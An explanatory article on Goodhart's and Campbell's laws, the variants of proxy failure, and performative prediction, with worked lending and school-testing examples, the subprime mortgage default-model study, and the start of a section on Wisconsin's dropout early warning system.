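# Gamed metrics and predictive models that alter their own training data

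## Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the difference between gaming and improvement

People change their behavior when a score is used to make decisions about them, and the score may then stop measuring what it did before. This problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It comes up wherever a number stands in for something harder to observe, including in schools, hospitals, lending and hiring, and in the machine-learning models that use such numbers to predict what a person will do.

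A vocabulary quiz shows the difference between gaming a metric and improving what it measures. A teacher hands out a list of 500 words and each Friday tests the class on twenty of them, picked at random. A pupil who gets sixteen right probably knows about 400 words. The results have no consequences, so pupils have little reason to try to raise their scores. Then the school announces that the quiz average will decide who moves into the top set. One pupil learns the remaining hundred words. Another gets that day's twenty words from a friend whose class sits the quiz in the morning, and learns only those. Both score twenty. The teacher takes a perfect score to mean that a pupil knows nearly the whole list, which is true of the first pupil but far from true of the second.

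The quiz score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of something harder to observe. The place in the top set gives the score *stakes*, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on it. The first pupil's gain is *improvement*, a higher score that comes from more of what the score is meant to measure. The second pupil's gain is *gaming*, a higher score without a matching rise in what the score is meant to measure. Cheating is gaming, but plenty of gaming breaks no rule. For example, if the teacher usually picked words from the first two pages, a pupil could game the quiz by revising only those pages.

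In the theory of testing, *reliability* is how consistently a score comes out when someone measures the same thing again, and *validity* is how far the score supports the conclusion people draw from it. The pupil with the helpful friend scores twenty every Friday, so the score is very reliable, but it has almost no validity as evidence that the pupil knows the list.

The two scores of twenty look identical to the teacher. To tell them apart, the teacher would need a second measure that has no stakes for the students, such as a surprise quiz on other words from the list. The same problem arises outside classrooms. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate automated decision systems, points to work in several disciplines on how hard it is to distinguish real gains in performance from strategic gaming.

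### Three statements of the problem

Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described Britain's experience after the authorities changed their approach to monetary management in 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in many countries wanted to hold down inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for an intermediate target that they could hope to manage. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a total such as cash plus certain bank deposits) that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, is supposed to have remarked, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry in Goodhart's own voice, acknowledges that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened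 the relationships anyway. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had made into targets.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated as a law that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". He has since described the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

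Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, approached the problem through public administration. Campbell's law states that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His police example shows damage to both the indicator and the activity it measures. Some American forces were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could leave complaints unrecorded until they had solved them, which made the statistic inaccurate. They could also undermine justice by offering a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar may not have committed.

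Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that once scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort the teaching. The evidence came from an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on gains on a test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that they had delivered the agreed goal, higher scores on that test. Most observers found this scandalous but were less sure about coaching pupils on similar items from other tests, where the line between gaming and improvement is still hardest to draw.

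The sentence most people quote as Goodhart's law came two decades later, in Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's essay on the spread of audit through British universities. It says that any measure people turn into a target "ceases to be a good measure". Marilyn Strathern was drawing on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had written the year before that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad one. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that the setting was examination performance. British universities grade degrees by class, and Strathern argued that the more students and employers expect a 2.1 (an upper second), the less a 2.1 separates one graduate from another, even if nobody cheats.

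Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and Strathern's version of Goodhart's law are three different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, money and income, that fails when a government relies on it. Under Campbell's, a measure becomes more corrupted the more it is used, and the thing it measures is damaged too. In Strathern's version, a measure stops being good as soon as it becomes a target, which is easier to remember but harder to defend. *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, a short post by a software developer, points out that people in the technology industry often cite Goodhart when they mean the social pressure Campbell described.

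There is a modest dispute over whether Goodhart or Campbell was first, though the answer matters little because they made different claims. The researcher Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell was first, and independently of Goodhart. According to *Goodhart Campbell convergent discovery*, a set of notes on the question, the case rests on talks that Campbell gave in 1974, with precursors from about 1969, whereas Goodhart's Sydney paper dates from July 1975. Manheim (2020) accepts that order in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. But the article that opponents of testing usually quote, as the Fordham Institute notes, is from December 1976, so Campbell was first only if the talks count. The two may also have been less independent than they seem, if the same economics influenced both. Both also had predecessors. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and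 colleagues, 2024) lists Robert Merton's 1940 work on bureaucracies, where officials come to serve the procedure instead of its purpose.

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas made a related argument, more rigorous than Goodhart's or Campbell's, against the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The coefficients in such a model summarise how people made decisions under the old policy. People decide differently under a new policy, so the old coefficients no longer apply. The usual example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be high when unemployment is low, which shifted when governments tried to exploit it. Nobody in Lucas's argument is cheating, and he thought forecasters had some hope of estimating how people would respond to a policy if it was a fixed rule that the public understood. Goodhart thinks his own law contains the core of this critique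 and adds that the authorities respond to targets too. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they met it, and may ignore manipulation of the figures when they notice it. Computer scientists now study a problem closely related to Lucas's, called *performative prediction*, in which using a model changes the data it is based on.

### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to come apart

The word "collapse" covers several mechanisms, some of which involve no gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

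The *regressional* variant needs nobody to react to anything. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy M as the goal G plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Anyone who selects people with a high M is selecting partly for a high G and partly for lucky noise. Take a school test with a mean of 100 and a reliability of 0.8. In test theory that figure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between pupils. The other fifth is luck, such as a good night's sleep or a reading passage on a familiar subject. The best estimate of a pupil's true level starts from the mean and keeps only 0.8 of the pupil's distance from it. For a pupil who scored 130:

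expected true level = 100 + 0.8 × (130 − 100) = 124

The formula is exact if true levels and luck both follow normal curves. A school that fills an advanced class with pupils who scored 130 should expect them to average about 124 on an equivalent test. This six-point drop occurs without any gaming. Low scores move up for the same reason, so a score of 70 implies an expected true level of 76. Campbell mentions rumours of remedial programmes that took only the pupils with the lowest scores on a first test, which can produce a gain on the next test even if the pupils are taught nothing.

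*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, treats this variant as the easiest to correct, since the adjustment takes one line of arithmetic. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both can be right, because the adjustment corrects the school's expectations but leaves the pupils' order unchanged if they all sat the same test. The school then admits the same pupils as before, including any who scored well by luck.

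How much this matters depends on the distribution of the noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the same equation and find that normally distributed noise produces only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, a higher M goes with a *lower* G among the very top scores. School tests are probably closer to the first case, while a sales league table in which one freak order can outweigh a year of skill is closer to the second.

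In the *extremal* variant, selection picks cases so extreme that the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Suppose a college finds that, among students who study between five and twenty-five hours a week, those who study longer tend to understand more, and it then awards scholarships to the applicants with the longest hours. The winners honestly report studying seventy hours a week. But nobody in the original data studied that much, and people who do may be exhausted, or may need the time because they are struggling. Sometimes the measuring instrument also fails at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and a test too easy for the best pupils has the same defect. These changes can be abrupt, so ordinary data are little help in predicting them.

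The *causal* variant begins with an action by the person who set the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose scores correlate, in part because both reward skill at taking tests. If a teacher trains the class in that skill, pupils will differ less in it. Any remaining correlation must then come from other factors, and the first test will probably predict the second less well, though the pupils may be no worse off. In the crudest case, the teacher changes the marks, which alters the metric without affecting what pupils have learned.

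That example shifts category if the teacher answers to a head who rewards good results. The teacher then has separate interests and is responding to someone else's measure, which makes this the *adversarial* variant, the closest to Campbell's law. Campbell cites an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to hurried, useless interviews. Staff rated by placements concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place. A better-known case is the English target that emergency departments should deal with patients within four hours. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* recounts Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's finding that managers kept patients in ambulances until they could be sure of meeting the limit, and relabelled trolleys in hallways as beds. Hospital trusts also brought in extra emergency staff and cancelled operations elsewhere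 for the period of measurement. Patients who came in that week may really have waited less, but the figure was gamed as a measure of how the hospital runs the rest of the year.

"Adversarial" is a harsh word for much of this. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026) describes British academics who manage their publication portfolios, bend research topics towards what they think journals want, and tune their teaching indicators. The think tank says some of them are only trying to survive in a demanding system. John and colleagues similarly put "gamed" in quotation marks because the people concerned may just be responding sensibly to the incentives they were given.

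The variants often occur together, but distinguishing them matters when interpreting evidence, because the regressional and extremal variants open a gap between score and goal even if no one changes their behavior. A fall in performance after selection is therefore poor evidence of gaming. An investigator also needs some sign that people changed what they did.

### How much of a targeted measure survives

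A measure that becomes a target can get worse and still be fairly good, so the popular wording, that it "ceases to be a good measure", is too strong if taken literally. Suppose scores on the test from the last example have a standard deviation of 15, which is a variance of 225. With a reliability of 0.8, true differences between pupils account for 180 of that and luck for 45. Now suppose that stakes are attached and each pupil gains some extra points by gaming, in amounts that are unrelated to how much the pupil knows and vary as much as luck does. The total variance rises to 270, and the share due to true differences falls from 80% to 180/270, or 67%.

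If gaming instead adds exactly ten points to every pupil's score, comparing this year's average with last year's is misleading, but the ranking of pupils is as informative as before. If weak pupils game hardest, the ranking loses more information than in the first calculation. The usefulness of a targeted score therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from it and how unevenly pupils game it.

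Measuring reliability would not reveal this problem. If the same pupils gain the same extra points each time because they keep the same coach, those points count as a lasting difference between pupils. The stable part of the variance becomes 225 out of 270, and reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.83 even though the test has become a less valid measure of learning. An exam board that checked only for consistency would conclude that its test had improved.

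John and colleagues reach a similar position from a much wider range of cases, from rat bounties to peacock tails. They use the term "proxy failure" to mean that a proxy diverges from the goal, not that it breaks down completely. They argue that basing rewards on an imperfect proxy always creates pressure towards divergence, but that other forces may hold this pressure in check. Some proxies stay informative even while everyone's score inflates. Others are hard to fake because what they measure directly causes them. In an interview with the University of Bonn (2023), one of the team likewise said that the pressure need not make a measure useless. John and colleagues concede that their idea that more complex systems are more prone to failure has not yet been rigorously tested.

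Campbell's second half, the damage to the activity itself, needs separate treatment, because a score can stay informative while the thing people care about gets worse, or lose information while it gets better. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper, has a small model that shows how much depends on the starting point. Two things matter, *x* and *y*, and their value is the sum *x* + *y*. Resources are limited, so that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Only *x* is measurable. Neth calls the two happiness and beauty, but they could as well be the skills that a test covers and the skills it leaves out. Someone who maximises *x* alone ends at about *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. A school that began at 3 and 3 has dropped from 6 to 4.25. One that began at 2 and 2 has gone from 4 to 4.25, a slight gain, even though it abandoned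 everything the test left out. With full information it could have reached about 6.64. Targets may therefore help a badly run school and harm a well-run one. (The economists' effort model adds pay to this kind of trade-off.)

Gaming becomes a serious problem only when three conditions hold. The first is an imperfect proxy, and replacing one proxy with another does not remove this condition, because nearly all proxies are imperfect. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Campbell's Law is like Campbell's Soup* (2013), a defence of standardised tests, objects that critics who cite Campbell seldom apply the law to teachers' grades, which often reward effort and participation and which pupils can also manipulate. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that abolishing a test abolishes gaming, but it does not show that tests and grades are equally easy to game, or that the same people would gain from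 it.

The second condition is stakes. Campbell compared Chicago's voting figures with its census figures. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the voting figures and mostly trusted the census. Campbell agreed with them, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything. In schools, the standard way to detect *score inflation*, a rise in test scores larger than the rise in learning, is to compare results on a test that counts with results on one that does not.

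The third is a way to raise the score that takes less effort than improvement. John and colleagues observe that actions which serve only the proxy are often easier, though this is an empirical matter and varies from case to case. In the vocabulary quiz, it depends on the timetable. When one class sits the quiz in the morning and another in the afternoon, the easiest way for an afternoon pupil to score twenty is to ask a friend in the morning class which words came up. If both classes sit it at the same time, with words drawn at random from all ten pages, a pupil who wants twenty has little choice but to learn the list.

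## How a deployed model changes the data it learns from

Suppose the school with the vocabulary quiz starts choosing its top set with a statistical model instead of by hand. It fits the model to records of several hundred past pupils, which show their quiz scores and whether they did well in the top set. It then gives this year's places to the pupils with the highest predictions. The quiz scores are the model's *features*, the information about a person used as input, and doing well in the top set is the *outcome*, the result the model predicts.

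Computer scientists call this supervised learning. A program searches through many rules for turning features into predictions and keeps the rule with the smallest average error on the records. This works if future pupils resemble past ones, so the standard theory assumes that every case, past or future, comes from one fixed probability distribution. The assumption suits weather forecasting, because a forecast of rain has no effect on the clouds, but it doesn't suit the school. Once pupils know that the quiz counts, some of them get the day's words from a friend. The pupils who win places get better teaching, which itself helps them do well. Nobody finds out how the rejected pupils would have done in the top set. When the school *retrains* the model, fitting it again on data gathered since it went into use, it relies on records that the first model helped to create.

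In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) named this problem in machine learning and developed much of its mathematics. A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the data later used to train or evaluate the model. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances such as "I apologise", because saying the words is the act of apologising.

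### Changed features, changed outcomes and missing outcomes

People change their features when they know, or can guess, what a model rewards. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a model that predicts students' success from the number of books in the family home. The number is useful at first because families who own many books tend to value knowledge. Then parents hear about the model and buy books. If the child never opens them, the parents have gamed the model, because the child's prospects are unchanged and the number of books has become a weaker predictor. If the child reads them, the feature and the outcome rise together, and the model may stay accurate. The theory of *strategic classification*, which studies how people change their features when each change has a cost, usually assumes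 that these changes don't affect the outcome, as when the books go unread.

Decisions can also change outcomes without changing the features. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment. The death is then recorded as a correct prediction, and retraining on such records exaggerates the risk for similar patients. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon return, a follow-up visit may prevent it, and retraining on those records understates the risk for similar patients who don't get a visit.

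Ordinary records seldom show how large such an effect is. Suppose a bank sets each interest rate purely by the applicant's predicted risk. High-risk applicants default more often, but they also all pay more, and no high-risk applicant in the records ever had a cheap loan. The bank cannot tell how many of the defaults its own rates caused. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this holds in general when the prediction follows from the features by a fixed rule. They also work out what the bank loses by ignoring the problem. Let α be the change in the outcome for each unit of change in the prediction. If the bank replaces one lending model with another, a forecaster who had learned the old pattern perfectly now makes an additional squared error of

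α² × (average squared difference between the two models' predictions)

If α = 0.25 and the two models' predictions differ by 0.2 for everyone, the addition is 0.0025. It is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two models make the same predictions.

The bank can measure the effect if its predictions contain some randomness or come in steps. When they come in steps, two applicants just on either side of a cut-off have almost the same features but pay different rates, so comparing them isolates the effect of the rate. Both approaches require a record of what the bank predicted for each person, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that data collection should routinely include this. A bank that doesn't keep this record may do worse with each update. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which proposes a test for whether predictions are changing outcomes, cites work in which heavy reliance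 on a model led to more false alarms once later versions were trained on cases the model had already made predictions about.

Decisions based on a model can determine which outcomes it later learns from. A lender sees whether approved applicants repay, but never sees whether rejected applicants would have. Overestimates of risk therefore tend to last longer than underestimates, because the people rejected get no chance to show that the model was wrong. Suppose one florist in ten defaults, but four of the twenty florists in the lender's first records did. The model puts the risk at 20%, which is above the lender's limit of 15%, so the lender rejects every florist from then on and gets no new records that could correct the estimate. If none of the twenty had defaulted, the lender would have lent to florists freely and soon discovered that the risk was higher than estimated.

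Records of approved loans can also lead a model to underestimate risk. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants with the same low credit score, 600 would repay and 400 would default. A loan officer calls their employers and, based on those calls, turns down 300 of the applicants who would default and, by mistake, 100 who would repay. Of the 600 people who get loans, 100 default, or 17%. The records include the score but not the calls, so a model trained on them links that score with a 17% risk. If the lender stopped making the calls and lent to all 1,000 applicants, 40% would default.

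A lender could fill the gap in its data by approving a few rejected applicants at random, though some of those loans would go bad. The equivalent in medicine is a hold-out set, a group of patients whom doctors treat without regard to the model. Fybish and Susnjak point out that this is ethically difficult because some patients then miss care that the model would have recommended.

### Where retraining settles

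The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority would cause activity that changed the result. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the reply that such a forecast can still be right to two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and some voters like to back a winner. Write ŷ for the forecast and R(ŷ) for the share the candidate gets after the newspaper prints it. If the forecast is 0, the real share cannot be lower, and if it is 1, the real share cannot be higher. So if R has no jumps, R(ŷ) = ŷ for some forecast from 0 to 1. The newspaper can print that number and be right, even though printing it changed votes.

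Perdomo and colleagues moved from a single public forecast to a model that makes a prediction for each person. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns features into predictions. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using the model θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss, or penalty for error, when the model meets a person with features and outcome Z, then the *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

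PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary supervised learning the distribution is fixed, so θ matters only through the loss. Here it also determines which data turn up. Retraining ignores that and simply finds the best model for the data that the current model θₜ has produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining produces the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. An example with just two groups of people shows that these properties can differ.

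Perdomo and colleagues describe the example as a biased coin, but it can also represent lending. Let X be +1 for applicants with a steady salary and −1 for applicants with irregular earnings. The lender predicts that a person will repay with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, where μ reflects the difference between the groups that would exist if the lender treated everyone alike, and ε is the strength of the performative effect. This effect arises because applicants with a higher predicted chance of repaying get cheaper loans, which are easier to repay. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, raising someone's predicted chance by ten percentage points raises the real chance by two and a half. The loss is the squared error.

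The lender begins with θ = 0, so it predicts a 50% repayment rate for everyone. Salaried applicants repay 60% of the time and the others 40%, so retraining gives θ = 0.1. The lender now offers the salaried group better terms, their repayment rate rises to 62.5%, and retraining gives θ = 0.125. The next round gives 0.131, and the sequence settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.133. At that point 63.3% of salaried applicants and 36.7% of the others repay, exactly as the model predicts. But the lender's own terms have widened the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to nearly 27.

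Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if three conditions hold:

- The loss is *strongly convex*: as a function of θ it curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ. There is then one best model for any set of data.
- The loss is *smooth*: its slope changes at most β times as fast as the model or the data change.
- The distribution map is *ε-sensitive*: when the model changes by some amount, the data move by at most ε times that amount. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one heap of data into the other.

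If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. Their data differ by at most ε times the distance between the models, and the curvature and smoothness of the loss ensure that the retrained models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the original two. If this factor is below one, every round brings the models closer, so all starting points lead to the same model. In the lending example, β and γ are both 2 and the factor is 0.25, and the distance to 0.133 does shrink to a quarter each round.

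Retraining works if people react weakly and gradually. Perdomo and colleagues also construct a case where they do not, which one can read as a traffic forecast. Suppose a navigation company predicts the chance of a jam on a short cut. If the forecast is below ½, every driver takes the short cut and jams it. If it is ½ or higher, they all stay away and the road is clear. A company that starts with a forecast of 0 gets a jam and retrains to 1, then gets an empty road and retrains to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. The drivers' reaction changes abruptly at ½, so Simon's argument fails and no stable forecast exists. The optimal forecast is ½, although it leaves the road empty every day and is therefore always off by ½. Perdomo and colleagues show that none of the three conditions can be dropped. Without strong convexity, for example, retraining can swing between two extremes however weak the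 reaction is.

### Learning and steering

In the lending example the stable model predicts perfectly well for both groups, so it is natural to expect that no model could do better. For an event with true probability p and prediction f, however, the average squared error has two parts:

p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The squared term is the error in the prediction. The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is greatest for an even chance and vanishes for a certainty. A model that changes p can therefore reduce its loss by making people more predictable. Putting the example's probabilities into the formula gives

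PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.5θ²

which is lowest at θ = 0.2, or μ/(1 − 2ε) in general.

| Model | θ | Salaried: predicted / actual | Irregular: predicted / actual | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for all | 0 | 50% / 60% | 50% / 40% | 0.2500 |
| After one retraining | 0.1 | 60% / 62.5% | 40% / 37.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% / 63.3% | 36.7% / 36.7% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.2 | 70% / 65% | 30% / 35% | 0.2300 |

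The optimal model predicts that 70% of salaried applicants will repay, but only 65% do. This exaggeration adds 0.0025 to the squared error, but it also moves both groups' repayment rates further from 50%, which reduces the error from uncertainty by more than that. The model therefore has a lower loss because it changes outcomes, even though its predictions match repayment rates less closely. If an analyst noticed the five-point error and retrained the model, θ would fall to 0.15 and the loss would rise.

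Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two routes to a low loss *learning* and *steering*. Let φ be the model now in use, and let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of the model θ on data D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on today's data, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in loss when the data shift in response to the new model, and making it negative is steering. Suppose the lender switches from the stable model to the optimal one. On today's data, the optimal model has a higher loss than the stable one, 0.2367 against 0.2322. Once the lender uses it, repayment rates shift and its loss falls to 0.2300.

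The gain is about 1% of the loss, and it leaves applicants with irregular earnings worse off, since their chance of repaying drops from 36.7% to 35%. "Optimal" in this theory means optimal for whoever chose the loss. A lender that cared more about repayment than accuracy would choose a different loss, and might then steer by making loans cheaper for everyone. Steering also takes power, so a small lender whose customers can easily go elsewhere has little influence on who repays, while a large platform can shift what people watch or buy to suit itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect the idea to antitrust investigations for this reason.

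A lender can check whether its model is stable by collecting current data, refitting, and seeing whether anything changes. It cannot check in the same way whether the model is optimal, because data collected under one model do not show what would have happened under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data, so retraining ends up close to the optimum when reactions to the model are weak. This bound can be loose. In the lending example it allows a gap of 0.5, while the true gap is 0.067. It also requires the loss to be strongly convex. Fybish and Susnjak report that outside such conditions retraining can settle on a stable model far from the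 best one, or even on the one with the highest performative risk.

### A mortgage model that stopped working

American subprime lenders, who served borrowers with poor credit histories, securitised (sold on to investors) about 30% of their new mortgages in 1997. By 2006 the share was almost 85%. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) used this change to find out why statistical models had badly underestimated defaults.

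Their explanation relies on two kinds of information about a borrower. Hard information is easy to verify, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by asking around, such as that the borrower may soon lose a job or that the appraiser has inflated the price of the house. Collecting soft information takes time, which is worth spending if the lender will bear the loss on a bad loan. Investors cannot verify this information, so they will not pay more for it. Across a national market, the more loans a lender expects to sell, the less reason it has to telephone employers or find out anything else that investors cannot see.

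Interest rates suggest that lenders stopped relying on soft information. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3% of the variation in borrowers' interest rates, and by 2006 they explained almost 50%. Rates for borrowers with the same credit score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where soft information matters most. More accurate credit scores could explain some of the closer fit, but they would not make a model worse at predicting defaults.

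Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, and the model's predictions were too low by 7.8 percentage points on average, so it missed more than half of the defaults. The average error grew to 14.7 points for 2005 loans and 25.5 points for 2006 loans. The model also became worse at telling borrowers apart. By a rough measure, its predictions explained 7% of the variation in defaults in the original data, but only about 3% for 2001 loans and 1% for 2006 loans. The borrowers' features kept the same names and definitions throughout, but lenders no longer did the screening that had once accompanied a given credit score.

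Three checks suggest that falling house prices cannot fully explain the model's errors. First, the model already predicted too few defaults among loans made up to 2004, whose first two years came before the national fall. Second, from 2003 its errors were larger for borrowers who had supplied little documentation, although they lived in much the same places as borrowers with full documentation and so faced similar house prices. Third, when Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to the earliest low-documentation loans and tested it on those from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off, the average error was close to zero. About half of the error remained even when they gave the model more recent data and the actual future house prices in each state, which no forecaster could have known.

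Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, raise a more serious objection. The 2009 study by Rajan and colleagues covered only securitised subprime loans. Kiefer and Mayock studied millions of mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016, and found that default models also failed on loans made after 2008, when that type of securitisation had almost vanished. Machine-learning methods failed as well as traditional statistical models. Kiefer and Mayock think the main cause is the changing economy, because the relationship between a borrower's features and later shocks, such as a fall in the value of the house, differs from one period to the next. Training on a mixture of good and bad years made the traditional models more stable but did little for the machine-learning method they tried.

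A failing default model is therefore weak evidence by itself that anyone changed their behavior. This does not overturn the earlier result, because models can fail for different reasons in different decades, and a changing economy does not obviously explain why the errors were worst where soft information mattered most. But the half of the error that remained after the house-price test is probably an upper limit on what lenders' behavior explains, since other changes in the economy may account for part of it.

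The case also fits performative prediction only in part. Rajan and colleagues measured the effect of securitisation, and did not compare lenders before and after someone deployed a default model. Securitisation is relevant because the models behind the ratings and prices of these investments used only hard information. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), argues that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even if unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower. The lenders did the gaming, and many borrowers may not have known that anyone was scoring them.

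### How much of the theory has met real data

By 2026 the mathematics had grown well beyond the first convergence proof. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions for models that update after every new case, for several institutions that compete over the same people, and for populations that react gradually. But they know of no study that has collected a distribution map from the real world, which would mean deploying many different models and recording how people responded to each. Such an experiment would be expensive and perhaps unethical, and it would cover only the models that were deployed.

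Researchers mostly combine real records with invented reactions. Perdomo and colleagues began this practice with a credit-scoring simulation. They took a public dataset of borrowers and assumed that each one would shift features such as the number of open credit lines by an amount proportional to a parameter ε and to the model's weight on that feature. They also assumed that these shifts changed nobody's chance of default. Such a simulation can show that retraining converges if people react as assumed, but it cannot test whether people react that way.

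Some of the assumptions look doubtful for real borrowers. In the basic theory, D(θ) depends on the model's exact parameters, which applicants almost never know. The theory also assumes that earlier models don't affect how people react, so a model that a bank brings back after ten years would meet the same reaction as the first time. And it describes people after they have finished adapting. Drivers may adapt to a new navigation system within hours, but loan applicants may take years to change their finances, and the bank then has to wait to see who defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude that repeated retraining is a practical way to reach a stable model only when data are easy to obtain, which usually means in a simulation. A bank that could retrain once every three years would need nine years to follow the two-group example from 0 to 0.131, and the economy would almost certainly change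 in the meantime.

An institution also usually sees only some of the people its model affects. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what an app's developers can learn about future users from present ones when both react to its predictions. In the worst case, present users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on present users but fails on the wider population. They prove limits on how large the resulting error can be and illustrate them with real data on assignments to job training. They also find that the more a model changes the world, the less the institution using it can learn about the world from the data.

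Field evidence is easier to get when predictions change only outcomes. If a school uses a pupil's past grades to predict whether the pupil will graduate, nothing that happens afterwards can alter those grades. Researchers then need to measure only whether pupils with the same record fare differently when the school receives a different prediction about them. Kehrenberg and colleagues say the practical obstacles are least severe in this setting, and the few studies with real data that they mention come from it.

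## Dropout warnings in Wisconsin schools

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used school records to estimate each pupil's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. The state launched it in 2012 and stopped publishing scores in October 2023.

In 2011 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker cut that money along with nearly $800 million of other school funding. The department then looked for a technological solution, according to *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, a summary of the news site The Markup's 2023 reporting. About 6,000 pupils a year were dropping out, most of them in the last two years of school, according to the department's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* fact sheet. The department hoped to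 find them several years earlier.

DEWS covered grades 6 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15), or about 225,000 pupils according to REL Midwest's *Making Connections* (2015). *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 40 features. They include the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and state test scores; the pupil's race, gender, disability and eligibility for free lunches; and school data such as average test scores.

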